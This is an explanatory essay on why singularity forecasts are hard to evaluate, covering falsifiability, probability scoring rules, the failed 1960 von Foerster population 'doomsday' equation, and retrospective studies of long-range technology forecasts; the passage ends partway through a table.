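# Why forecasts of a technological singularity are hard to evaluate

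## What a singularity forecast claims and how a forecast is scored

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that earlier ways of projecting the future stop working. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in which a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could build one better than itself. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularised the name "the Singularity" in 1993. People have been predicting dates for the event since 1960, and some of those dates have passed.

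A singularity forecast that names a date is hard to check even when that date arrives, because it is unclear what to look for and what to conclude if nothing happens.

### Three meanings, and what each lets an observer check

Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the term in the literature. At least a decade earlier, the economist Robin Hanson had complained on a mailing list that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it (quoted by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1998). Three of the meanings matter most for testing forecasts: a formula that reaches infinity, an intelligence explosion, and a limit beyond which prediction fails.

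The most literal singularity claim is a formula in which some quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose a quantity X, such as the stock of knowledge, grows at the rate X′ = gX^φ, where g is a positive constant. If φ is 1, growth is exponential and X stays finite forever. If φ is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic: the percentage growth rate rises with X, and X reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find the infinity itself plausible. *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, by the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017), compares it with the planetary model of the atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus. The model's equations implied that the electrons would crash into the nucleus, a point of infinite attraction, in far less than a second. Physicists took this as proof that the model was wrong and spent decades replacing it with quantum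 theory.

So an observer can check whether and when the data leave the curve, but cannot look for the infinity itself. Sandberg, who is less critical of such models than Hut, says that a curve may fit well for a long time before it leaves the domain where it applies, and that the infinity may then represent an abrupt change of regime. This defence is fair if the forecaster described the new regime beforehand, but otherwise almost any later history would fit the forecast.

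An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which machines able to improve machine intelligence produce ever more capable successors. The philosopher David Chalmers uses "singularity" in this sense in *The Singularity*. So does David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, who describes growth fast enough to leave artificial agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than their makers. Yudkowsky (2007) offers something closer to a measurable quantity. In his strong version, each improvement in intelligence triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. At an average of 0.9, the chain dies out after about ten improvements in all, while at 1.1 it keeps growing until it meets some physical limit. An observer could track how much of the design work machines do and whether the time between generations shrinks. But there is no agreed unit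 of intelligence for judging whether two improvements are of similar size.

In the remaining sense, which is Vinge's own, a singularity is a point where "our old models must be discarded". This gives an observer very little to check in advance. One could score ordinary forecasts for years and see whether they suddenly got worse, but the claim includes no prediction of what would happen instead.

Yudkowsky points out that the strong versions of these meanings conflict, although the modest versions support one another. For example, extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts the view that nobody can predict anything after that arrival. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, in which progress would by then be much faster than the old trend. If progress still followed a smooth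 curve in 2060, that would count for one kind of singularity and against another, so a forecaster has to choose which kind to predict.

### What can refute a forecast

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. His favourite example was general relativity. Einstein's theory and Newton's gave different figures for how far the sun shifts the light of distant stars, so when Arthur Eddington measured the shift during the eclipse of 1919, at least one of them had to fail. Popper contrasted this with psychoanalysis. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts, he argued that Freud's theory could explain a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dives in to save it equally well. Popper also wanted the parties to agree on the refuting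 observation before making it, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes from his work of 1963. Forecasters now call such an agreement a resolution criterion, a rule set in advance for which observation makes a forecast count as true or false.

Whether observations can refute a claim depends largely on its form. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no observation refutes "unicorns exist", because a search that finds none leaves other places to search. "A singularity will happen some day" has the same form as the unicorn claim. It may be true, and somebody may one day verify it, but no number of years without a singularity can refute it, because one could still happen later.

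"A singularity will happen by the end of 2045" is a better forecast than one with no deadline, because it sets a date after which it can be judged false. It could be confirmed at any time before then but refuted only afterward, so if someone makes this forecast at the end of 2026, it can't be refuted for nineteen years.

"There is a 30% chance of a singularity by 2045" is more honest and even harder to refute. The forecaster allowed for a singularity but thought it more likely not to happen by then, so neither outcome contradicts the forecast. Popper recognized this difficulty in coin tossing, where even a thousand heads in a row do not strictly contradict the hypothesis that a coin is fair, because a fair coin has a tiny chance of producing them. Scientists deal with this by deciding to treat very improbable results as ruled out. That works for a thousand tosses, but not for a single event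 given a 30% chance, because neither outcome is very improbable.

A missed date does not necessarily refute the theory behind it either. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where that planet had to be, and observers found Neptune there in 1846. Popper approved of this because it produced a new prediction that could have failed, but he disapproved of Marxists who explained the survival of capitalism by unspecified counter-revolutionaries. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that if nobody had found Neptune, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere or the telescope and still kept Newton's laws.

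By that standard, there are good and bad ways to postpone the predicted date of a singularity. A forecaster who moves it from 2030 to 2040 and names a milestone (a nearer and better defined event that serves as a sign of progress) that should occur by 2033 has done roughly what the astronomers did. Moving the date without naming a milestone only delays the test of the forecast by ten years.

### Whether the hypothesis is testable at all

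In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, the essayist Freddie deBoer argues that the idea of runaway AI fails Popper's test of falsifiability. He says nobody has set criteria for when runaway AI has begun, so nobody can declare a prediction of it wrong. As he puts it, "That which is not definable cannot be falsifiable." He adds that the vagueness suits journalists, grant-seekers and companies that want to support their share price.

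Chalmers argues that AI will lead to AI+ (more than human intelligence) and then to AI++ (far more). In a commentary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected that Chalmers, in a talk, would not define any of these terms and hedged every step with the words "absent defeaters". Chalmers (2012) kept the hedge in a later reply to critics, concluding that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless specific defeating conditions obtain. Such a clause can be harmless, since every engineering prediction assumes that no freak accident destroys the equipment. But forecasters have to fix the list of defeaters beforehand, or they can add whatever prevents a singularity to it afterwards.

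Defenders of the hypothesis have a good answer, and Popper's own account of science supports it. He thought that scientific predictions typically take the form "if X happens, then Y will happen". Unconditional predictions are rare in science and succeed mainly with isolated, repetitive systems such as the planets. The intelligence explosion is a conditional claim: if machines come to match people at designing AI, far more capable machines will follow within a few years. If machines reached that level and then stayed there for a decade with ample computing power, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, even if no one had ever attached a date to it.

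DeBoer's charge therefore applies to an undefined singularity but not to a well-stated conditional. Before the conditional can be proved wrong in practice, someone has to set a test for "match people at designing AI" and a number for "a few years", and the condition has to come true. Popper allowed that a bare claim that something exists can become testable once it is part of a definite theory. For example, chemists searched in vain for element 72, hafnium, until Niels Bohr used his theory to predict its properties.

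### Predicting what nobody yet knows

Another of Popper's arguments threatens even a carefully dated forecast. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that no scientific method can predict this growth because we cannot anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow. He concluded that no one can predict the future course of history, and that there can be no theory of historical development comparable to theoretical physics. He used the term "historicism" for the belief that such a theory is possible. In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest illustrates the decisive step, that we cannot anticipate future knowledge. A person who had a clear idea in 1957 of the internet and how it would work would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper also argued more formally that no scientific predictor, human or machine,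 can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

Several writers have used this argument against singularity forecasts. Christian Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, accepts the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions as interesting personal views, and objects only when futurists present exponential curves as laws that give those views scientific status. Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, uses Popper's distinction between laws and trends. Astronomers can predict that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because gravity will work then as it does now, but Moore's law is only a trend, and trends stop.

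Masrani also reports the replies of Max Daniel, then a scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Daniel pointed out that climate forecasts for 2100 also depend on future knowledge, for instance about batteries or carbon capture, and nobody rejects them for that reason. He thinks AI forecasts differ from them only in degree. Masrani answers that AI forecasts, unlike climate models, don't rest on physical laws. This is a fair point and a reason to spread one's probabilities about AI widely, but hardly a reason to have none.

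Popper's argument concerns the content of future knowledge, and one can estimate the probability of a discovery without knowing its content. A mathematician may give a conjecture a 20% chance of being proved within ten years without knowing how the proof will go. The estimate requires a clear idea of what would count as a proof and some experience of how often similar problems are solved. Popper left room for such estimates when he said that his argument did not rule out conditional social predictions. The argument does count against detailed accounts of life after a singularity, and against arrival dates derived from a supposed law of history. Forecasters can still give probabilities for when a capability will arrive, but their skill at doing so has to be tested.

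### Scoring a probability

Nobody can score the sentence "the singularity will arrive around 2045". An invented replacement might read: "By 31 December 2045 the World Bank will have reported a calendar year in which world output, after inflation, at least doubled. Probability: 30%." This version has a defined event, a date, a probability and a resolution criterion. The criterion must still say what happens if the World Bank revises its figures or stops publishing them, and it may also need to name a referee. Resolving a forecast is like accepting an observation in science, which Popper compared to a jury's verdict because it is a decision reached under agreed rules that may later have to be revised.

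A question precise enough to score is always narrower than the idea that prompted it, so its answer may not show whether a singularity has happened. Output might double in a year of recovery from a catastrophe without a singularity, and machines might become incomprehensibly intelligent before output statistics showed it.

With a set of such questions one can compute a score. The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over N questions one takes the average:

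Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened (p if the event occurred, 1 − p if it did not):

Logarithmic score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower scores are better for both. Suppose three people answer five questions. Ana gives moderate probabilities, Ben is nearly certain every time, and Cal says 50% to everything.

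| Question | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (happened) | 80% | 99% | 50% |
| 2 (did not happen) | 30% | 1% | 50% |
| 3 (did not happen) | 10% | 1% | 50% |
| 4 (happened) | 60% | 1% | 50% |
| 5 (did not happen) | 20% | 1% | 50% |
| **Brier score** | 0.068 | 0.196 | 0.250 |
| **Logarithmic score** | 0.284 | 0.929 | 0.693 |

Ana scores best under both rules. Ben beats Cal on the Brier score but loses to him on the logarithmic score, entirely because of question 4. Before averaging, Ben's penalty on that question is 0.98 under the Brier rule, where the maximum is 1, and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule, which has no maximum. If he had said 0%, his logarithmic score would be infinite. The choice of rule matters for singularity forecasts because some forecasters are almost sure a singularity will happen and others are almost sure it will not.

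Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but announces p. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so it is lowest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 30% and announces 30% has an expected score of 0.21. Rounding down to 0%, or "it won't happen", raises the expected score to 0.30.

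Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. For example, someone who gives every day the local average chance of rain will be well calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone choose a dry day. The scores above therefore also reward forecasters for telling likely cases from unlikely ones.

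Measuring calibration takes many questions. If a perfectly calibrated person gives 70% to each of ten unrelated events, it would be unsurprising for anywhere from five to nine of them to happen. With a hundred events, the usual range narrows to about 61% to 79% of them. The singularity is one event, so asking a thousand experts about it still gives only one outcome to score them against. Asking one expert about 2030, 2040 and 2050 doesn't help much either, since the three answers will largely be right or wrong together. An evaluator can look instead at how the same people did on other questions, but most of those concern smaller matters and nearer dates, and skill at them may not carry over.

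### What a quiet decade is worth

A single outcome that cannot refute a forecast can still be evidence for one forecast over another. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence by how many times more probable the outcome is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening by 2040 under a slow theory and a 40% chance under a fast one. If the event happens, the ratio is 0.4/0.1 = 4 in favour of the fast theory, and someone who began undecided between the two would become 80% confident in the fast theory. If it does not happen, the ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in favour of the slow theory, and the same person would become only 60% confident in the slow theory.

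Silence, then, is evidence, but weak evidence. To reach odds of 20 to 1 by silence alone would take eight independent tests of this strength, whereas three events would do it in the other direction. (The logarithmic score measures the same thing. After a silent 2040 the two theories' scores on this question differ by 0.405, which is the natural logarithm of 1.5.)

The evidence is even weaker before the deadline. If each theory's probability is spread evenly over fifteen years, five years without the event favour the slow theory by a ratio of about 1.1, which would barely change anyone's mind. The evidence is weak because the fast theory gave a 60% chance of no event by 2040. If it had given the event a 95% chance, reaching 2040 without the event would favour the slow theory by 0.9/0.05, or 18 to 1.

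## The 1960 equation that put a population singularity in November 2026

A forecast that gives a figure for every year can fail long before its final date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) made such a forecast in *Doomsday*, a short article in the journal *Science*. They fitted an equation to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues described a singularity in population rather than machine intelligence, but technology drove it, because more people would develop better technology, which would support still more people.

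The predicted day has passed. A month earlier, the United Nations figure for world population was about 8.3 billion, as DeGeurin reported in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The equation was roughly right for about thirty years after 1960, but by 2026 it had been badly wrong for more than fifteen years.

### Why the equation reaches infinity

The simplest model of a population has each person adding to it at a constant net rate a, which is births minus deaths per head. If N is the population, then

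dN/dt = aN

and growth is exponential. Biologists often assume instead that a falls as N rises, because crowding makes food scarce, and the population then levels off. That works for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people were different because they communicate. People can form coalitions until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. The authors therefore let growth per head rise with population:

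a = a0·N^(1/k)

Here a0 and k are constants that the data have to supply. Putting this into the first equation gives

dN/dt = a0·N^(1 + 1/k)

To solve it, divide both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrate. The result is that N^(−1/k) falls in a straight line as time passes:

N^(−1/k) = (a0/k)·(t0 − t)

The date t0 is where that line hits zero. When N^(−1/k) is zero, N is infinite. Rearranging gives the equation in its usual form,

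N = K/(t0 − t)^k, where K = (k/a0)^k

If k is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the population, so ten times as many people add new people a hundred times as fast. Economists later explained why this might happen, and Korotayev sets out their explanation in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*. Suppose population always rises to the limit technology allows, and everyone is equally likely to invent something. Then a world with ten times the people has about ten times the technology and ten times as many inventors to build on it.

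When k is 1, each doubling takes half the time left before t0, so infinitely many doublings fit in before that date and the population becomes infinite. In 1960, 67 years were left, so the first doubling takes about 33 years, the next 17 and the next 8. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

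Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, though they left the year 1958 out of the calculation. They reported these values:

- t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The root mean square error, a measure of the typical gap between curve and data, was about 7%, which is close for a formula with three constants and data that cover the fall of Rome and the Black Death. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, wonders how anyone did such a fit in the age of the slide rule. He suspects that the 1960 authors chose t0 somewhat informally and then fitted the other two constants, which is much easier. If so, the ±5.50-year margin is less reliable than it seems.

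The paper supports its date by calculating that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But this only shows that older data pointed towards the same year. The curve also fails in the distant past, because it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The paper reports this and explains that its assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back, but it is less careful about where the assumption might fail in the future.

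### When the world left the curve

With these constants, the equation gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, 5.0 billion for 1990, 6.9 billion for 2000, 10.9 billion for 2010 and 27 billion for 2020. The 2010 figure is higher than the world's population has ever been.

The table compares the curve with population figures from several sources. The 1960 figure comes from Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and the 1966 figure from *‘Doomsday’* (1966), an article in the Press, a New Zealand newspaper. The 1976 figure comes from the demographer Nathan Keyfitz, who wrote in September of that year that the world was passing 4 billion, in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (1977). The 1997 figure comes from Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997), and the 2023 figure is a World Bank figure given in Yakovenko (2025), *The End of Hyperbolic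 Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

| Date | Equation (billions) | Reported (billions) | World compared with equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 6% above |
| August 1966 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 9% above |
| September 1976 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 8% above |
| July 1997 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 8% below |
| July 2023 | 54 | 8.1 | 85% below |
| October 2026 | about 2,000 | 8.3 | over 99% below |

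So the world's population stayed ahead of the equation's curve for about three decades and then fell behind it. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993. That fits Willms's finding in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway between the equation's publication and its predicted doomsday.

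The growth rate fell below the equation's prediction before the total population did. According to the equation, population grows each year by the fraction 0.99/(t0 − t), which is 1.5% in 1960, 1.8% in 1972, 2% in 1977, 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. In the early 1970s the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner put the population at 3.7 billion and its growth at 74 million a year, or 2%, a little faster than the equation required. The rate has declined since then (*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search*, 2018), so from 1977 at the latest, the population was growing too slowly to match the equation. The total stayed above the curve for about sixteen more years only because of the lead it had built up.

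This explains why writers disagree about when the equation failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the start of the divergence to a few years after 1960. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) describes a widening gap evident from the late 1970s, and Shendruk says the formula was right until the 1990s. Anyone testing a predicted path before its end date should decide beforehand whether to test the level or the rate, and how large a miss counts as failure. The 1960 paper's own 7% would have been a reasonable threshold. By that standard the curve was clearly wrong by 2010, when the world had at least 24% fewer people than the curve predicted.

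The forecast can be tested before its last few years because the curve becomes enormous well before it becomes infinite. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom Gibbs interviewed, points out that the date has an error of five and a half years, which extends the forecast to May 2032. But each date within that margin implies a different population curve. If t0 is May 2032 and the other constants stay the same, the equation requires 8.3 billion people by 2010, sixteen years before the world had them, and 21 billion by the middle of 2023. Doubling the margin, so that t0 falls in 2037, still gives about 13 billion for 2023.

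### The critics and the later checks

*Science* printed several letters in reply to the article, and the argument continued into 1962. Some readers objected that the doubling time could not shrink to zero because pregnancy takes nine months. This is correct, but the limit would matter only in the last few years before 2026, so it does not explain what was wrong with the curve in 1990. Demographers preferred projections built from birth and death rates and distrusted a formula that ignored both. Critics also complained of a "suspicious simplicity", according to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*.

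Another objection was that the equation treats the world as one communicating population, even though people in Tasmania, Hawaii and Central Asia had no contact with one another in the year 1000. Korotayev, who defends hyperbolic models, thinks this is a large part of why social scientists dismissed them as "demographic adventures of physicists". He answers that most people already lived within a single connected system, which spread from the Middle East and incorporated East Asia in the third millennium BCE. This helps explain why the equation fits past data, but it doesn't justify extrapolating it.

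The most useful objection was based on what parents were doing. In September 1963, Scientific American's *Population* noted that the world's population would grow sixfold in a century at the then-current rate, but that recent history suggested people "acting in their own private interest" would cut the rate, as they later did.

For a long time, though, the equation's critics seemed to be wrong. In 1975 von Hoerner calculated that the singularity was 54 years away, counting from 1972, which put it in 2026 again. The same year, James Serrin reported in *Science* that doomsday was on target. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby followed in 1987 with "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Both papers were right about the total population, although a population ahead of schedule also meant that the equation's forecast was slightly too low. But by 1987 the growth rate had been lower than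 the equation predicted for at least ten years, so a critic who compared growth rates that year would have reached the opposite verdict from the same census data.

In 2010 two authors still disagreed about whether the data fit the model. Willms added the figures since 1960 and found that the data no longer supported it. *Hominid evolution* (2010) reported that no significant deviation was yet clearly observable, but its version of the curve used a later singularity and a longer time scale, chosen because they gave a better match in the long run.

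### A forecast or a warning

In autumn 2026 *Science* revisited the article in a piece by Javier Birchenall, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that Birchenall credits the modelling and the early successes and records the eventual failure, but misses the joke. Rocha says von Foerster wanted to show that a fixed model of a changing society is hopeless, and that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

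There is good evidence that von Foerster did not expect infinitely many people. Time reported this in 1960, and the choice of day was plainly a joke. The fitted value of 2026.87 points to a few days in mid-November, including Friday the 13th, which was also von Foerster's birthday. The date spread more widely than its margin of error. By 1966, according to the Press, a scientist named Robert White-Stevens was predicting "standing room only" on 13 November 2026, with 50 billion people. The fitted equation passes 50 billion in the spring of 2023.

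The article's subtitle also makes the forecast conditional. Population will approach infinity on the date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Taken strictly, the forecast cannot fail, because any population that stays on the curve must reach infinity at t0. The United Nations published a similar calculation at about that time, in which each person would have one square metre to live on in 600 years, and added that this could never happen. Time's *The Numbers Game* quoted the calculation with approval, and nobody counts it as a failed forecast.

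But von Foerster and colleagues went further than their subtitle. They wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with the population for at least three more generations, so that their descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. The claim about technology has held up fairly well so far, but the prediction of doomsday has not. They can't excuse that prediction by saying it was conditional, because they gave reasons to think the condition would hold.

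"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" proposed that society avoid the singularity by building a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to an average of just over two children per family, and the paper suggested heavy taxes on larger families as one way to do it. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, as Shendruk notes, so the proposed cut has more or less happened. One might say that the world heeded the warning and escaped.

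The warning probably did little to slow population growth. Global growth peaked in the 1960s, too soon for an article in *Science* to have reversed it, and birth rates kept falling in countries where few people can have heard of von Foerster. According to a summary of Roodman's research by Open Philanthropy, the funder where he worked, better farming simply meant more people for most of history, but in most of the world women are now having fewer children while living standards rise. Cohen says von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That criticism is fair to the equation, in which growth per head depends only on the number of people, but not to the article, which ends by urging people to have fewer children.

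If the warning had worked, however, the forecast "disaster will follow unless people act" would have been neither confirmed nor refuted, since nobody would have seen what happens when people don't act. A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving separate probabilities for the two cases. For example, a forecaster could say, "If the world birth rate is still above 30 per thousand in 1990, there is an 80% chance that population will pass 10 billion by 2010. If it is below 30, the chance is 10%." An evaluator would then learn in 1990 which probability to score. The forecaster can also give a probability that people will act, which can be scored separately. Von Foerster and colleagues named the action clearly but gave no probabilities, so an evaluator cannot credit their warning if people heeded it or fault it if people would have acted anyway.

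### Moving the date

Several researchers have fitted curves of the same family to newer or different data. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, got 2052 ± 10 years for both population and economic indices. That range begins in 2042, ten years after the 1960 range ends, so at least one of the two margins was too narrow. Such margins can be too narrow because they measure how far the date could move if the curve is right, and leave out the chance that the curve is wrong.

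The data also determine the date less precisely than its decimals imply. Yakovenko points out that Johansen and Sornette tried singularity years of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on the population figures and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A modest change in the exponent therefore makes up for a twenty-year shift in the date. Yakovenko calls the three years arbitrary and thinks the exponent is simply 1.

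The growth rate alone also gives a date for the singularity, because in the original equation the time left is 0.99 divided by the growth rate. Growth of 2% in 1972 puts the singularity about 50 years away, in 2021 or 2022. By the time Roodman wrote, growth was about 1% a year, which puts it 99 years away. That moves the date to around 2119, nearly a century later than the 1972 growth rate implied.

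Some refits give a date earlier than 2026. Korotayev shows that if von Foerster and colleagues had had figures for world output from the year 1 to 1973, they could have predicted an economic doomsday on Saturday, 23 July 2005. The curve fits those figures with a correlation above 0.999, yet the date passed more than twenty years ago. An equation can evidently fit two thousand years of history closely and still fail completely within about thirty years.

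Roodman made the most careful attempt. His model uses world output since 10,000 BCE and includes random shocks, so it gives a probability distribution for the date instead of a single value. The growth rate rises roughly as the 0.55 power of output, the median date for output to become infinite is 2047, and the probability that output never explodes is about 10^−69. Such probabilities assume that the model is correct. Roodman says that the projection conflicts with the laws of physics, and takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its recent steady growth suggests. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse.

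There is a real argument for using economic output instead of population. When births fell, the link between wealth and population broke, but richer economies could still pay for more research. In his essay *1960* (2019), Scott Alexander argues that the slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity, and that AI might bring it back by turning money into researchers without needing more people. This version keeps the feedback and includes a condition for it to resume, but it differs from the hypothesis published in 1960 and needs its own tests, such as whether economic growth is speeding up.

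Even a correct theory of accelerating growth might give a poor date for the singularity. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation to a more general growth law. The approximation holds only while the population is small relative to a scale set by the model, so it is no longer valid near t0, the singularity date it is used to calculate.

Yakovenko's refit is the easiest to test. He plots 1/N against time, where N is world population, so a hyperbola becomes a straight line that reaches zero when the population becomes infinite. From about 1800 to 2000 the points lie close to a line that would reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 they bend away from it. He therefore replaces the infinity with a peak of about 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline. The United Nations figure for world population is already above that peak. The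 World Bank figures he fitted run slightly lower, but they stood at 8.06 billion in 2023 and, at growth of 1% a year, would have passed his peak by the end of 2025.

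## The 1967 forecasts for the year 2000 and other long-range technology forecasts

The population equation of 1960 was a single forecast, and one failure is a poor guide to how often long-range forecasts come true. Estimating that requires many forecasts whose dates have passed. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed "one hundred technical innovations very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". The book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that Kahn had co-founded.

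### How the hundred innovations turned out

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported how a panel of experts graded the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the method. The eight judges had experience in a range of sciences, in industry and in universities. Each of them independently gave every forecast one of five ratings:

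1. "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true
2. "Okay", for a good prediction that had come true
3. "Not yet"
4. "Oops", for one that was just wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard. The best ratings went to cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many applications of lasers. The worst went to human hibernation (for hours or for months), nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap missile defence.

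The pass mark was so strict that a forecast could fail even when most of the panel thought it had come true. For example, if five judges rated an innovation "Okay" and three rated it "Not yet", the average was about 2.4 and the forecast failed. The scale also combined whether a forecast came true with how much merit it had, so one judge's "Bingo" for boldness could offset another's "Not yet". The judges disagreed considerably, especially about loosely worded items such as new techniques for keeping fit, so another panel might well have reached a different total.

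Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than 45%. They wrote that responsible people could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true. He rejects a milder reading, in which they gave most items a 65% to 90% chance, because the book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, with odds as high as five to one in favour, or 83%. He reasons that every item on the main list should therefore be above 83%. That argument is a little too strong, since one list can be less likely than another overall even if some of their probabilities overlap.

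The forecasts are overconfident whether each item is read as having a 90% or a 70% chance of happening. If 45 of the 100 items happened, the Brier score, for which lower is better, would be 0.45 at 90% and 0.31 at 70%. Assigning 50% to every item would have scored 0.25.

Albright divided the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, while no other field did better than about 50%. The fields averaged only eleven forecasts each, so the 80% is not very precise, but the gap is large. Albright attributes it to the fact that computers and communication equipment were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which made their future easier to predict. He advises forecasters to look for such sustained trends.

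The economist John Kay argues that someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. He thinks the Hudson Institute made this mistake. Only in electronics would such a projection have been too low. Forecasters in 1967 therefore had several impressive trends to follow and had difficulty knowing which one would last. By 2002, when Albright gave his advice, it was clear that the trend in electronics had lasted.

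### Horizon, method and field in larger samples

One book cannot show whether its authors were typical. In 2011 and 2012 the Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of Bryce Space and Technology, checked a much wider range of technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports results from the first round. That round had 310 verified forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

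The researchers counted a forecast as successful if its error was no more than 30% of its horizon, the number of years between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would pass if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, about 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more. Of nine attributes the researchers recorded, including publication type and the technology's maturity, only the horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant influence on accuracy.

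Open Philanthropy then commissioned a similar study of forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) examined forecasts about technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Year 2000* and the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*. Mullins and her colleagues could verify 435 forecasts, of which 152 (35%) succeeded. Of the 32 by Kahn and Wiener, 12 succeeded. Albright had used a different selection of their forecasts.

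Mullins found no decline with horizon. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did as well as forecasts for ten. This seems to contradict the earlier study, but the 30% rule makes long forecasts easier to pass. A ten-year forecast has a window of seven years and a thirty-year forecast has one of nineteen. Mullins also calculated how often a random guess would succeed, and an appendix gives the figure for every horizon. Putting those figures beside the results changes the picture:

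| Horizon | Forecasts that succeeded | Success rate of a random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 (34%) | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 124 (34%) | 13–22% |
| Over 20 years | 94 of 252 (37%) | 23–38% |

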